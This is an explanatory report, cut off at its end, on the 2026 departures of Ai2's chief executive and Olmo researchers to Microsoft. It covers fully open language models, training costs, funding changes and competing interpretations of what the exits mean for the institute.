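# What the March 2026 departures to Microsoft mean for the Allen Institute for AI

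## The institute, its open models and the people who left

In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, lost its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna to Microsoft. By the middle of May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own advanced models under Mustafa Suleyman. Ai2 is best known for Olmo, a family of language models that it publishes with their training data and code, and most of the ten had worked on it.

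Although only ten of Ai2's roughly 200 people left, their departures raised doubts about its future, partly because the group included the core of the Olmo effort and partly because of what the board's chair, Bill Hilf, had said when Farhadi's exit became public. Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the cost of very large open models was "extraordinary". He said the board had to weigh whether philanthropic money was best spent on keeping pace with companies that spend billions. In May, Ai2 told GeekWire that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission had not changed.

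### Ai2 before March 2026

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to pursue AI research for the common good. OpenAI began a year later, and Allen died in 2018. Ai2 is separate from the Allen Institute, a bioscience nonprofit in Seattle that Allen founded in 2003.

Ai2 has no shareholders and is funded by donations and grants. For most of its history, by far its largest funder was first Allen's company Vulcan and then his estate. In 2022 the estate was providing more than 95% of Ai2's $100 million in funding, according to figures that Oren Etzioni, then the chief executive, gave GeekWire. The main backer today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation created on Allen's instructions.

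Etzioni ran Ai2 from its founding until the end of September 2022. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute who directed its Aristo project on machine reasoning, became interim chief executive on 1 October (Ai2, 2022). The board members who took part in the search for a permanent chief executive included Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington; Peter Lee, a senior research executive at Microsoft; and Hilf. They narrowed more than 50 prospects to six finalists and chose Farhadi, who succeeded Clark on 31 July 2023.

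Farhadi, a computer vision specialist and University of Washington professor, had joined Ai2 in 2015 and co-founded its spinout Xnor.ai. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine learning work there before returning to Ai2 as chief executive. Ai2 released 111 models in 2024 alone, according to a count GeekWire published early the next year. Farhadi said at the time that Ai2 would keep working on every stage of model building, but that it also wanted to learn how to get "from a model to a solution". An alliance of cancer research centers was one of the first tests of that effort.

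### Open-weight and fully open models

A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A model is *open-weight* when anyone can download those numbers, as with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Users can run such a model on their own machines, train it further and study its internal workings, but the developer may keep the training data and code private.

A *fully open* model comes with its weights, training data, training code and evaluation tools. Ai2 also publishes *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the technical report on the last full generation of Olmo before the departures. It uses the term "model flow" for the full set of stages, checkpoints, data and software dependencies that went into the finished model.

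Few developers release this much. When the Associated Press asked why, Farhadi guessed that some training data contains questionable material, and that companies regard the data as their most valuable property. Stanford's Marin project, the Swiss model Apertus and the LLM360 group are among the others that do. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base models outperformed those of all three.

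An experiment on factual knowledge shows how the extra material is useful. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital city of France is", and a researcher wants to know which training documents led to that answer. With the weights alone, the researcher can confirm that the model has the fact and perhaps find where the network stores it, but the weights contain no record of the training documents or their order.

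Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a way to answer the question by going back to a saved Olmo checkpoint and changing what the model read next. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a stretch of training between two checkpoints, and pick test questions on which the model shows the behavior of interest at the end of that stretch, such as facts that it has just learned.
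2. Search the documents that the model read during the stretch for ones that might be responsible. For the French capital, these could be documents in which "Paris" and "France" both appear.
3. Edit those documents so that the two words no longer appear together, and leave all the others alone.
4. Load the earlier checkpoint, train it again over the edited documents, and put the same questions to the new model and to the original one.

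The two models share a starting point and differ only in the edited text, so the edits cause any difference in their answers. Most earlier work had to rely on weaker evidence, a correlation between how often two words occur together and how reliably a finished model reproduces the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues also used the procedure to study gender bias, by swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions. However, the available methods for finding the relevant documents did not fully explain the models' knowledge or biases.

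None of this is possible with an ordinary open-weight model. Step 2 requires the training documents in their original order, and step 4 requires the training code, an early checkpoint and the optimizer state, which is the running record a training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Ai2 has released such material since the first Olmo models. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced them, lists more than 500 checkpoints for each model, one for every 1,000 training steps, and tools for looking up the data used at each step.

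Noah Smith, who wrote *Rewriting History* with three others, also works at Ai2, but many outside groups use the same releases. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) cites work by researchers at Northeastern, Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin, among others, and argues that outsiders need this evidence to test a developer's assurances about safety and reliability.

### How Ai2 makes a model

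Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and the difference between them matters for judging what Ai2 lost.

*Pre-training* comes first and usually costs the most. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across an enormous body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Two shorter phases followed, one on 100 billion tokens the team chose to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and one on long documents. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage of text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

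*Post-training* turns the base model into one that follows instructions, reasons through a problem or uses tools. The Olmo team did this in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

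Ettinger and colleagues report that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from start to finish, on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pre-training and its two follow-up phases took about 47 of those days, and post-training took only about 9. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would have cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes the experiments needed to develop the training recipe, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates account for 82% of the total effort in some cases.

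Three families of models come up throughout any account of the departures:

- **Olmo** (OLMo in earlier releases) is Ai2's family of fully open language models. The first appeared in February 2024, and Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.
- **Tülu** is a family of open post-training recipes and the models that Ai2 makes with them, often starting from another developer's base model. For Tülu 3, in the fall of 2024, the team took Meta's Llama 3 base models and tried to beat Meta's own post-training.
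- **Molmo** is Ai2's family of open multimodal models, which work with images or video as well as text. Molmo 2 added video understanding, and its version with 8 billion parameters beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks.

These models were never the most capable in the world. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead post-training on Tülu 3 and Olmo, wrote in his Interconnects newsletter post *Farewell Ai2* (2026) that the work had been influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance". Lambert sees the best of it as research infrastructure that lets other people ask precise questions about training. On that view, Ai2 most needs to keep its ability to produce complete, well-documented models that are good enough to be worth studying.

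### Who left, and when

Hilf and Farhadi had discussed a change of leadership for about six months before it became public, so their talks began around September 2025, before the release of Olmo 3. In November, Suleyman announced Microsoft's Superintelligence team (Fortune, 2025).

Ai2's staff learned at an internal meeting on Thursday 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was stepping down. Farhadi's last day was Friday. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. Clark became interim chief executive for the second time while the board began looking for a permanent one. Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, that all of Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded, and that work on Olmo would continue. Farhadi had not yet named a new employer.

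The following week, Hajishirzi and Krishna were still representing Ai2 at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose, where Hajishirzi sat on a panel about open models with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The week after the conference, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring both of them, along with Farhadi and Lebrecht. Hajishirzi co-led Olmo and was a co-principal investigator on OMAI, a $152 million project to build open models for science. Krishna had led the development of Molmo. GeekWire called the departures "a notable collective loss" for Ai2. Clark replied that a "broad, experienced team" would carry on the institute's work.

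Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna left Ai2 but kept their faculty posts at the University of Washington's Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. Many Ai2 researchers also hold academic positions in Seattle.

The full size of the move became clear only in mid-May, when GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. Besides the four from March, it named six researchers:

- Luca Soldaini
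- Kyle Lo
- Dirk Groeneveld
- Pete Walsh
- Matt Jordan
- Jake Poznanski

All six had worked on Olmo's pre-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the second generation, credits 18 people with developing the base models, including these six. Ai2 confirmed that they had left but said only that this happened "earlier this year", so it is not clear whether they left together. Microsoft confirmed that they had joined its Superintelligence team.

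Lambert left around 1 June and announced it in the farewell post the next day. Lambert had come "very close" to taking a job in industry in the preceding weeks, but chose to keep working on open models and open science independently, with the details still to settle. This exit therefore doesn't count among the departures to Microsoft. In the post, Lambert wrote warmly about Ai2 and expected its research culture to survive a "rebuild" there. As Lambert's exit shows, the figure of ten is a minimum for the people Ai2 lost in the first half of 2026, because it covers only those who went to Microsoft and whom GeekWire could identify by May.

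## Three views of what the departures mean

Most of what Ai2's leaders, former staff and reporters have said about the departures supports one of three views. On the *continuity view*, Ai2 lost a few people, and its mission and programs carry on. On the *loss view*, it lost much of its ability to build leading fully open models. On the *redirection view*, cost and funding were already moving Ai2 away from building large models, and the departures followed from that. Few people hold only one of these views. For example, Bill Hilf, the board's chair, made the main argument for the redirection view but promised in the same interview that work on Olmo would continue.

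### The continuity view

Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, has made the fullest case for continuity. When Farhadi's exit became public on 12 March, Clark said in a statement to GeekWire that Ai2's mission was still to conduct AI research for the common good and turn open research into practical benefits. His case became harder to make less than two weeks later, because Microsoft was hiring Hajishirzi, who had helped lead both Olmo and OMAI. Clark replied that the remaining team had "the expertise and continuity needed to carry this work forward", GeekWire reported.

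Clark made a longer argument in a Q&A that Ai2 published in early May, listed in its *Newsletter archive* as "What's next for Ai2". His priorities were open models, longer-term research, and applied work in scientific discovery, environmental science and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other physical machines). He justified them partly by Ai2's history. Paul Allen had created Ai2 to take a "longer-horizon view" and to work in the open, and Clark said this commitment had become more important, according to the excerpts in GeekWire. On this reasoning, Ai2's purpose never depended on one leader or one family of models.

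A spokesperson took the same position in mid-May, after GeekWire had identified ten former staff at Microsoft. The phrase "a small number of departures" is fair by headcount, since ten people are about 5% of a staff of 200. The spokesperson also pointed to a computing cluster that Ai2 had just brought online for OMAI.

Ai2's announcement of that cluster contains more specific evidence for continuity. It introduced Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who had returned as its research lead. Beltagy said the team planned to work on new model architectures, natively multimodal models, reinforcement learning and "scaled pretraining". The plan for pretraining matters most here, because pretraining is the expensive stage and an institute withdrawing from large models would probably drop it first. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, had also stayed.

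The announcement also addresses the worry about cost. Companies spend much of their computing budgets on experiments and intermediate results they never publish. Ai2 publishes such work, so other laboratories can build on it instead of repeating it. If each hour of computing does more good this way, Ai2 can be worth funding without matching the companies' budgets. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only while Ai2 runs training projects ambitious enough for others to learn from.

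Clark's description of the mission is hard to test, because it would still fit an institute that gave up language models and built only tools for climate scientists. His claim about the remaining team's expertise is easier to test, as is Beltagy's research plan, because later releases could prove them wrong. Ai2 has at least been consistent on openness. In July it restated its commitment to sharing training data and code, and on 30 November it announced a series of fully open releases covering model training, research agents and multimodal AI.

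### The loss view

The view that the departures are a loss for the institute rests mainly on GeekWire's finding in May that the core of the Olmo effort had gone to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* had called the departures "a major loss" well before that, when it had only three names to report.

The seniority of those first people to leave helps explain the reaction. In its March newsletter, Ai2 (2026) listed Hajishirzi as senior director of AI and co-lead of both Olmo and Tülu. Krishna was director of PRIOR, the team behind Molmo. Within weeks, Ai2 had lost a leader of each of its three main model families.

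The departures also look larger when compared with the Olmo team instead of the whole staff. The six researchers whom GeekWire added in May make up a third of the 18 people credited with developing the base models for Olmo's second generation. Even that share may understate the loss if a team's skill lies partly in how its members work together. In the Interconnects post, Nathan Lambert looked back on Tülu 3 and the last two generations of Olmo and wrote that "the sum far exceeded the individual parts". He thought it would be incredibly hard for anyone to repeat such a long run of projects.

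Ai2's openness gives it some protection. When a team leaves a secretive company, much of its method can leave with it, but the people who now run Olmo have the published data, code and checkpoints from its earlier generations, so they can repeat what their predecessors did. They still have to work out what to try next, and this exploratory work can take up most of the effort in a training project. Experienced researchers are probably most valuable here, because they have a sense of which experiments are worth running.

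In June the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked whether Olmo models trained from scratch were coming to an end. Ai2 could stop making them and still publish good language models by applying its own post-training to another developer's open-weight base model, as the Tülu 3 team did with Llama. That would save most of the time and cost of a new model. But if the other developer had kept its training data private, Ai2 could not publish that data, and nobody could repeat the experiment on the capital of France with the new model. Ai2 would therefore lose much of what makes Olmo unusual if it stopped training from scratch, however well the replacement models performed.

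Lambert is most pessimistic about post-training, and describes fully open recipes for it in the farewell essay as "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back. Lambert based this on how quickly other laboratories, open and closed, were improving their models with newer methods. One is on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. Another is training on agentic workflows, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps.

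This judgment only partly supports the loss view. It applies to every developer of fully open models, and the gap can widen because others speed up or because Ai2 slows down. Lambert did not blame the Microsoft hires for the gap. The six researchers GeekWire named in May had worked on Olmo's pre-training, although Microsoft said its recruits from Ai2 would work partly on post-training.

### Lambert's hopes for Ai2

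Lambert is much warmer about Ai2 elsewhere in the essay, praising it for caring about the research process, what it shares and, above all, its people. Lambert expects this culture to last "through the rebuild" and also thought Ai2 had "plenty of resources" for research with real impact. Lambert had little reason to flatter a former employer about its finances, even in a farewell message, after harshly assessing open post-training in the same essay. These remarks are close to Clark's position, except that Lambert concedes, with the word "rebuild", that Ai2 had lost something it needed to replace.

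Other passages fit the redirection view better. Lambert recalls that once Olmo 3 was out, it was clear that "some changes were coming". Lambert never got another big post-training project going, although many colleagues did great work in the spring of 2026. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, so this suggests that something was changing before Farhadi's exit became public. Lambert does not say what it was. It could have been money or research plans, or Lambert may have sensed that the chief executive would leave, since Hilf and Farhadi were already discussing it.

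Lambert doesn't fault the individuals who move to companies, but blames a system in which scientists struggle to find support for bold work in the public interest, while the fear of missing out, especially on money, draws them toward industry. Lambert urged the colleagues who remained to keep Ai2 "as ambitious as possible" and to keep trying to influence the cutting edge of AI. That doesn't have to mean building the largest models. Lambert is most excited about medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks, which could work alongside the leading commercial models at a much lower price.

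### The redirection view

Hilf argued for this view in March, when GeekWire asked him why Farhadi could not pursue large-scale research at Ai2. He cited the cost and the board's doubts about the best use of philanthropic money, and said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He also pointed to Ai2's practical work on climate, conservation and health.

The scope of this argument depends on what counts as "extreme-scale", and Olmo 3 probably doesn't qualify. If its $2.75 million training run was only 18% of the total effort and exploratory work was the rest, computing for the whole project would have cost about $15 million. Ai2 had $100 million in funding in 2022, and OMAI alone is worth an average of $30 million a year, so Ai2 seems able to afford models of this size.

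On those figures, Hilf could say without contradiction that extreme-scale work was very hard for a nonprofit and that Olmo would continue. But if companies keep raising their spending, the board will eventually have to choose between paying for much larger training runs and accepting that Olmo will fall further behind the companies' models.

The preferences of Ai2's main backer also support the redirection view. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was starting to fund Ai2 by proposal and would probably favor applied work over open foundation models, though the fund said it was still developing its strategies.

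Farhadi has since described a change in the field that could make donors less willing to pay for open models, if they conclude that others can now supply what Ai2 used to provide. In GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), an August profile, he called himself "a big advocate of open source" but said that there were now more credible Western open-source models, and businesses forming around them. These do not necessarily replace fully open models, because a company can build a business on open weights while keeping its training data private.

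Farhadi's remarks also complicate Hilf's account of why Farhadi left. Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, but in August Farhadi predicted that companies would compete more on cost, reliability and specialization than on building ever larger models. He said that few places could combine models, business data, infrastructure and customers as Microsoft could. A nonprofit research institute could not have offered him that combination, even with a much larger computing budget.

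Hilf said the board wanted the next chief executive to have scientific depth, experience managing a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and acknowledged that few people have all three. This description doesn't suggest a retreat from openness, but such a leader could take Ai2 toward either larger models or more applied work.

### Where the views part

The three views overlap a good deal. Ai2 could keep its mission and keep publishing its data and code while losing people it can't soon replace. Its board and main backer could already have been reluctant to pay for larger models. In that case, Clark, GeekWire and Hilf would all be right about what they emphasized.

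The three views disagree about what caused the departures, how much expertise the institute lost, whether its model programs are still as ambitious, and whether its funding is secure. Each view leads to different predictions.

| Disputed point | Continuity view | Loss view | Redirection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the exits | People made individual career choices, and Ai2's plans stayed the same. | Microsoft attracted a team that Ai2 still wanted and needed. | Limits on cost and changes in funding came first and gave model builders a reason to go. |
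| Expertise lost | The remaining staff and a few new hires can do the same work. | Ai2 struggles to produce another full generation of Olmo, above all in pre-training. | Ai2 lost model builders and does not try to replace all of them. |
| Ambition of the model programs | Ai2 trains a successor to Olmo 3 from scratch, at a similar size or larger. | Ai2 still aims for leading fully open models, but they come late or fall short. | Ai2 chooses smaller or more specialized models, even where it could build larger ones. |
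| Security of the money | Funders go on supporting both open models and applied science. | Money is available, but Ai2 lacks the people to turn it into leading models. | Total funding may hold up, but more of it goes to applied projects. |

The continuity view is easiest to test on ambition, but counting releases isn't enough, because Ai2 could match its 2024 total of 111 models without training one large language model from scratch. A full successor to Olmo 3, with its data, code and checkpoints, would be much stronger evidence. Ai2 released three generations of Olmo in the 21 months to November 2025, so at that pace the next would have been due in the second half of 2026. A delay of a few months would prove little, though, because the team missed its original target for Olmo 3 before any of the ten had left. Lambert writes that it had wanted to release the model by June or July 2025.

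The loss view and the redirection view are harder to tell apart, because both predict fewer large models. If Ai2 recruits experienced pre-training researchers and attempts a large model that disappoints, a shortage of expertise is the more likely explanation. If it has suitable researchers but uses them and the new cluster for other work, its priorities have probably changed. Since April, Ai2 has led most of its monthly newsletters with agents, robotics or partnerships. That fits the redirection view, but headlines are weak evidence of how Ai2 divides its budget.

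The redirection view also needs evidence that Ai2's plans or funding were changing before March 2026. If they changed only afterwards, the departures may have caused the new direction, because an institute that has lost its model builders has good reason to work on other things.

All three views are consistent with Hilf's assurance that Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded, but they differ about later years. OMAI's five-year term gives Ai2 some security, but support from the Fund for Science and Technology may eventually depend on individual proposals. Ai2 could then raise as much money as before, but its main backer might not pay for another general-purpose Olmo.

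## Why the researchers left

The redirection view depends on whether Ai2's money or plans were changing before March 2026. The loss view fits better if Microsoft drew away people who would otherwise have stayed. There is some evidence, of varying quality, for both views and for the argument about cost that Bill Hilf made when Farhadi's exit became public. Hilf and Farhadi have spoken on the record, while GeekWire's account of the funder's role relies on unnamed sources.

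### The cost of training

The estimate of about $15 million for Olmo 3's computing came from scaling up the price of one training run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a better basis because it counts chip hours for the whole project. Developing both sizes of Olmo 3 took 8.34 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The final training runs used 1.49 million of those hours, and experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings used the other 6.85 million. At $2 per hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used in the technical report, the total is $16.7 million. This excludes salaries and another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer, where the team generated training data.

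OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, gives an idea of what a frontier model cost at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimated the size of GPT-4.5's training cluster and the length of the run, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. The table applies the same $2 rate to the low and high ends of those estimates.

| | Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | GPT-4.5, low estimate | GPT-4.5, high estimate |
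|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1,024 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 56 | 90 | 165 |
| Chip-hours (chips × days × 24) | 1.38 million | 86.4 million | 396 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $2.75 million | $173 million | $792 million |
| Multiple of Olmo 3's cost | 1 | 63 | 288 |

The true cost is probably well inside that range, since the cluster and the duration are unlikely to have both been at the same extreme. Companies also spend money on more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, or 300 times the $16.7 million for Olmo 3, although OpenAI's spending covered many models. These figures are old for the field and probably understate the gap that Ai2's researchers faced in early 2026.

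The gap also affects how quickly researchers can try ideas. The work on Olmo 3 would keep a cluster of 1,024 chips busy for 339 days. A cluster of 40,000 could in principle do the same work in nine days. In practice it would take longer, because some experiments depend on the results of others, but a team with that much hardware could still test far more ideas in a year.

Costs are rising even for models that stay the same size. In an earlier study of Ai2's models, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments took about half of the computing. For Olmo 3 the share was 82%, which they attribute to the growing number of training stages, each with its own data and settings to test. Reasoning models raise costs further because reinforcement learning requires them to write many long answers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens for Olmo 3. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took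 17 times as much energy as post-training the version that answers directly.

The carbon emissions from developing Olmo 3 were roughly eight times those in the earlier study, though part of the increase comes from counting more of the data center's power use. If the next generation needed even four times as much computing as Olmo 3, it would cost about $67 million, or two-thirds of Ai2's funding in 2022. Ai2 could not fund many such increases, so Hilf's concern has some basis.

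Still, cost doesn't explain the timing very well. Companies were already outspending Ai2 by a wide margin when it released the first Olmo in early 2024, and the team stayed to build two more generations. More likely, something else changed in 2025 or early 2026, either the researchers' prospects at Ai2 or what other employers could offer them.

### A new main funder

Ai2's main backer had changed from Paul Allen's estate to the Fund for Science and Technology. The foundation was created in 2022 and worked quietly for three years, according to Halverson in *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*. It launched publicly on 27 August 2025, with $3.1 billion and a plan to give away at least $500 million over four years. Allen's sister, Jody Allen, chairs its board and also sits on Ai2's.

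The Fund for Science and Technology covers bioscience, the environment and what it calls "AI-for-good". Its target works out at $125 million a year. The estate's support for Ai2 in 2022 was at least $95 million, about three-quarters of that amount. It isn't clear whether the target includes Ai2, because the fund's *Focus Areas* page mentions its support for the institute as an addition to its other work on AI. If Ai2's money comes out of the same budget, the fund has a strong reason to look closely at how the institute spends it.

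In late March 2026, unnamed people told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its overall annual funding for Ai2 with a proposal-based process, and that this had played a role in the departures. They also expected the fund to favor applied work over open foundation models such as Olmo.

Such a change would affect Olmo more than most of Ai2's other projects. Ai2's leaders can decide how much of an annual budget to spend on language models, whereas a proposal system lets the fund judge each project before paying for it. A tool for climate scientists has identifiable users and a purpose that is easy to describe. Olmo is harder to justify in advance because most of its computing goes into experiments with uncertain results, and much of the benefit goes to researchers elsewhere.

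A spokesperson for the fund told GeekWire that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same". This is consistent with the account of the new process, since Ai2 could keep the same mission while its main backer asked for proposals and turned some down.

GeekWire didn't name its sources, so readers can't tell whether they worked for Ai2, the fund or neither, or whether they had an interest in blaming the fund. They also described what they expected the fund to prefer, and the fund may not have made any decision about Olmo. Its grants since then are better evidence of its preferences.

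The Fund for Science and Technology made its first four grants to the Benaroya Research Institute, Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Seattle Children's and the University of Washington's College of the Environment. The university announced that the college's share was $10 million, for work on climate solutions, prediction and monitoring. By April 2026 the fund had also announced support for environmental DNA surveys, deep-ocean monitoring, glacier research and geospatial work on climate resilience. These grants fit the preference for applications, but they are weak evidence about Olmo, since none of the recipients was likely to propose a general-purpose language model.

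In September, the fund made a much larger and more revealing award, committing $95 million to AI BioDesign, a project to design biological molecules that don't exist in nature. The project will run for at least five years, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026). Of the total, $46.1 million will go to the Allen Institute, a bioscience nonprofit separate from the Allen Institute for AI. The other researchers come from the University of Washington and Fred Hutch. The Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* describes the planned results as open AI models, datasets and tools.

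The fund is therefore willing to pay for building open models, at least when they serve a particular science. It also seems able to afford another Olmo. AI BioDesign will cost up to $19 million a year, slightly more than all the computing for Olmo 3 cost, although the $19 million presumably also covers staff and laboratory work. The question for Ai2 is whether the fund would spend a similar amount on a general-purpose language model.

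Ai2 also has to share the fund with the Allen Institute, whose primary supporter is the fund. GeekWire's *Fund for Science and Technology* page lists a new $400 million effort by the Allen Institute to develop gene therapies for brain diseases. If the fund pays for much of that, Ai2's proposals will compete with an expensive biology program for money.

Some evidence suggests that the fund is open to more than safe, practical projects. Lynda Stuart, its first chief executive, told the Seattle Times at the launch that many funders were bad at supporting early-stage ideas and that "we're fine with risk". Stuart (2025) made a similar case that October in a MedCity News essay calling for a new vision for scientific funding. An ambitious training experiment could fit that philosophy, though Halverson's example is taking a biomedical idea from a scientist's first thought to early clinical trials.

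Stuart left on 8 May 2026, nine months after the launch. She said that the fund would have "different leadership" for its next phase, and GeekWire reported no reason. Her departure made the fund's plans for Ai2 harder to predict, but the AI BioDesign grant four months later followed much the same direction. Companies also pay for applied work at Ai2. In November, Google agreed to give it about $5 million to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change, as Bishop reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (2026). The $5 million would cover less than a third of the computing cost of Olmo 3.

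### Microsoft's need for model builders

Microsoft's side is easier to document. The company had relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models and had agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) as part of the partnership, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). AGI usually means a system about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The companies then renegotiated their deal, and on 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team. *Superintelligence* refers to hypothetical AI well beyond human ability.

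Suleyman calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that stays under human control and helps with problems in areas like medicine and materials science. Fortune interpreted the label as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of other companies. The team also had a commercial purpose. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described it as part of Microsoft's attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race, and GeekWire reported that the company wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

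To do that, Microsoft needed people who had trained models from scratch. It had already recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic when it hired the first four from Ai2. GeekWire singled out the Ai2 group's expertise in developing open models and training them efficiently. Efficiency is valuable even to a company with far more computing power than Ai2. A method that saved 10% on a $500 million training run would save $50 million, three times what all the computing for Olmo 3 would have cost.

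Microsoft could also have studied Ai2's published recipes without hiring anyone. By recruiting the people who developed them, it gained their experience of what had failed and their help with new problems. Suleyman praised Farhadi for Ai2's output of over 100 models in one year, and noted how often other scientists cite Hajishirzi's work on natural language processing. He said the new recruits would help pursue humanist superintelligence, which is a very broad goal. The only more specific task Microsoft has mentioned for the Ai2 group is post-training.

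At about the same time, in mid-March 2026, Microsoft reorganized its work on Copilot, its AI assistant, and Suleyman stopped overseeing the consumer version to concentrate on the Superintelligence team. Windows Report's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Team With Key Hire* said the change would let him work more on models. The Ai2 researchers were therefore joining a group that had just become its leader's main responsibility.

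Farhadi explained in a LinkedIn post in late March that he was moving to explore "what becomes possible when AI is built from within a frontier ecosystem", which he thought went beyond what a frontier lab could do alone. By "ecosystem" he probably meant the combination of resources at Microsoft that he described in August, which suggests that this combination was part of the attraction from the start.

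The post did not list Ai2's finances as a reason for the departures. This is only weak evidence that finances didn't matter, because departing executives rarely criticize their former backers in public. When he stepped down, Farhadi had said Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength" and pointed to investments from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

The others may have had different reasons from Farhadi's. Sophie Lebrecht had worked with him at Xnor.ai and Apple before following him to Ai2, so she may have wanted to keep working with him. Hajishirzi and Krishna could join Microsoft and keep their posts at the University of Washington, which made the move less of a break with academic life. Pay may also have mattered. GeekWire's report on the March hires gives no figures, but Nathan Lambert wrote in his farewell essay that many scientists, including him, feel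 the financial pull of industry.

### The order of events

The sequence of events helps to narrow down the causes, even though some of the dates are approximate.

| Date | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | The Fund for Science and Technology launches publicly. | The fund |
| Around September 2025 | Hilf and Farhadi begin to discuss a change of leadership. | Hilf, on the record |
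| 6 November 2025 | Microsoft announces the Superintelligence team. | Suleyman, on the record |
| 20 November 2025 | Ai2 releases Olmo 3, after which it is clear that "some changes were coming". | Ai2 for the release, Lambert for the changes |
| 12 March 2026 | Ai2's staff learn that Farhadi is leaving. | Hilf, on the record |
| Late March 2026 | News breaks of the first hires by Microsoft and of the fund's move to proposals. | Farhadi and Suleyman for the hires, unnamed people for the proposals |

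Hilf and Farhadi began talking roughly two months before Microsoft announced its team, so the announcement cannot have prompted their first conversations. Microsoft could have approached Farhadi privately before then, but there is no public evidence that it did. Or he may have decided to leave before he knew where he would go.

The fund's launch was closer in time to the start of the talks, and Ai2's leaders had probably dealt with the fund before it became public. However, GeekWire's report does not date the change to proposals. If the fund had told Ai2 about it by the summer of 2025, the change could have helped persuade Farhadi to leave. If the change came in early 2026, it could have influenced only the people who left later. Farhadi's planned exit may even have contributed to the change, if the fund decided to review its support because it knew that Ai2 would soon have a new chief executive.

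Ai2 had enough money for its immediate plans. Hilf said Farhadi had wanted to make sure the 2026 programs were fully funded before he stepped down. But the last two generations of Olmo came out about a year apart, so researchers starting another in early 2026 would have needed to know what Ai2 could pay for in 2027. Doubts about funding after 2026 could therefore have affected their decisions about whether to stay well before any money ran out.

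Lambert's account of the months after Olmo 3 is consistent with such doubts, but also with uncertainty about the leadership. The team did keep improving the model, and according to Ettinger and colleagues it extended one reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would have cost about $226,000, much less than a new generation of the model.

Hajishirzi's departure is the hardest to explain by funding alone. She was helping to lead OMAI, which has an average of about $30 million a year. That is more than the computing for Olmo 3 would have cost, although OMAI has other expenses and its models are meant for science. Its new computing systems came online in May, less than two months after the news that she was leaving. Whatever the fund intended, she was leaving a large project that already had money for open models. The attraction of Microsoft, or of continuing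 to work with Farhadi, probably influenced her decision more than any shortage at Ai2.

Microsoft's recruitment is the best-documented cause, and it most directly explains why so many people from Ai2 joined the same team. The fund's move to proposal-based funding probably made leaving easier for people who wanted to build general-purpose models. This only partly supports the redirection view, because the claim that funding contributed to the exits comes from unnamed people, and the fund's later grants show only that their account of its preferences was plausible.

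## What expertise Ai2 lost and who leads it now

The ten people who went to Microsoft were about 5% of Ai2's staff, but most came from the much smaller group that trains its language models. The Olmo 3 technical report lists eight of the ten as authors, including three of its five technical leads.

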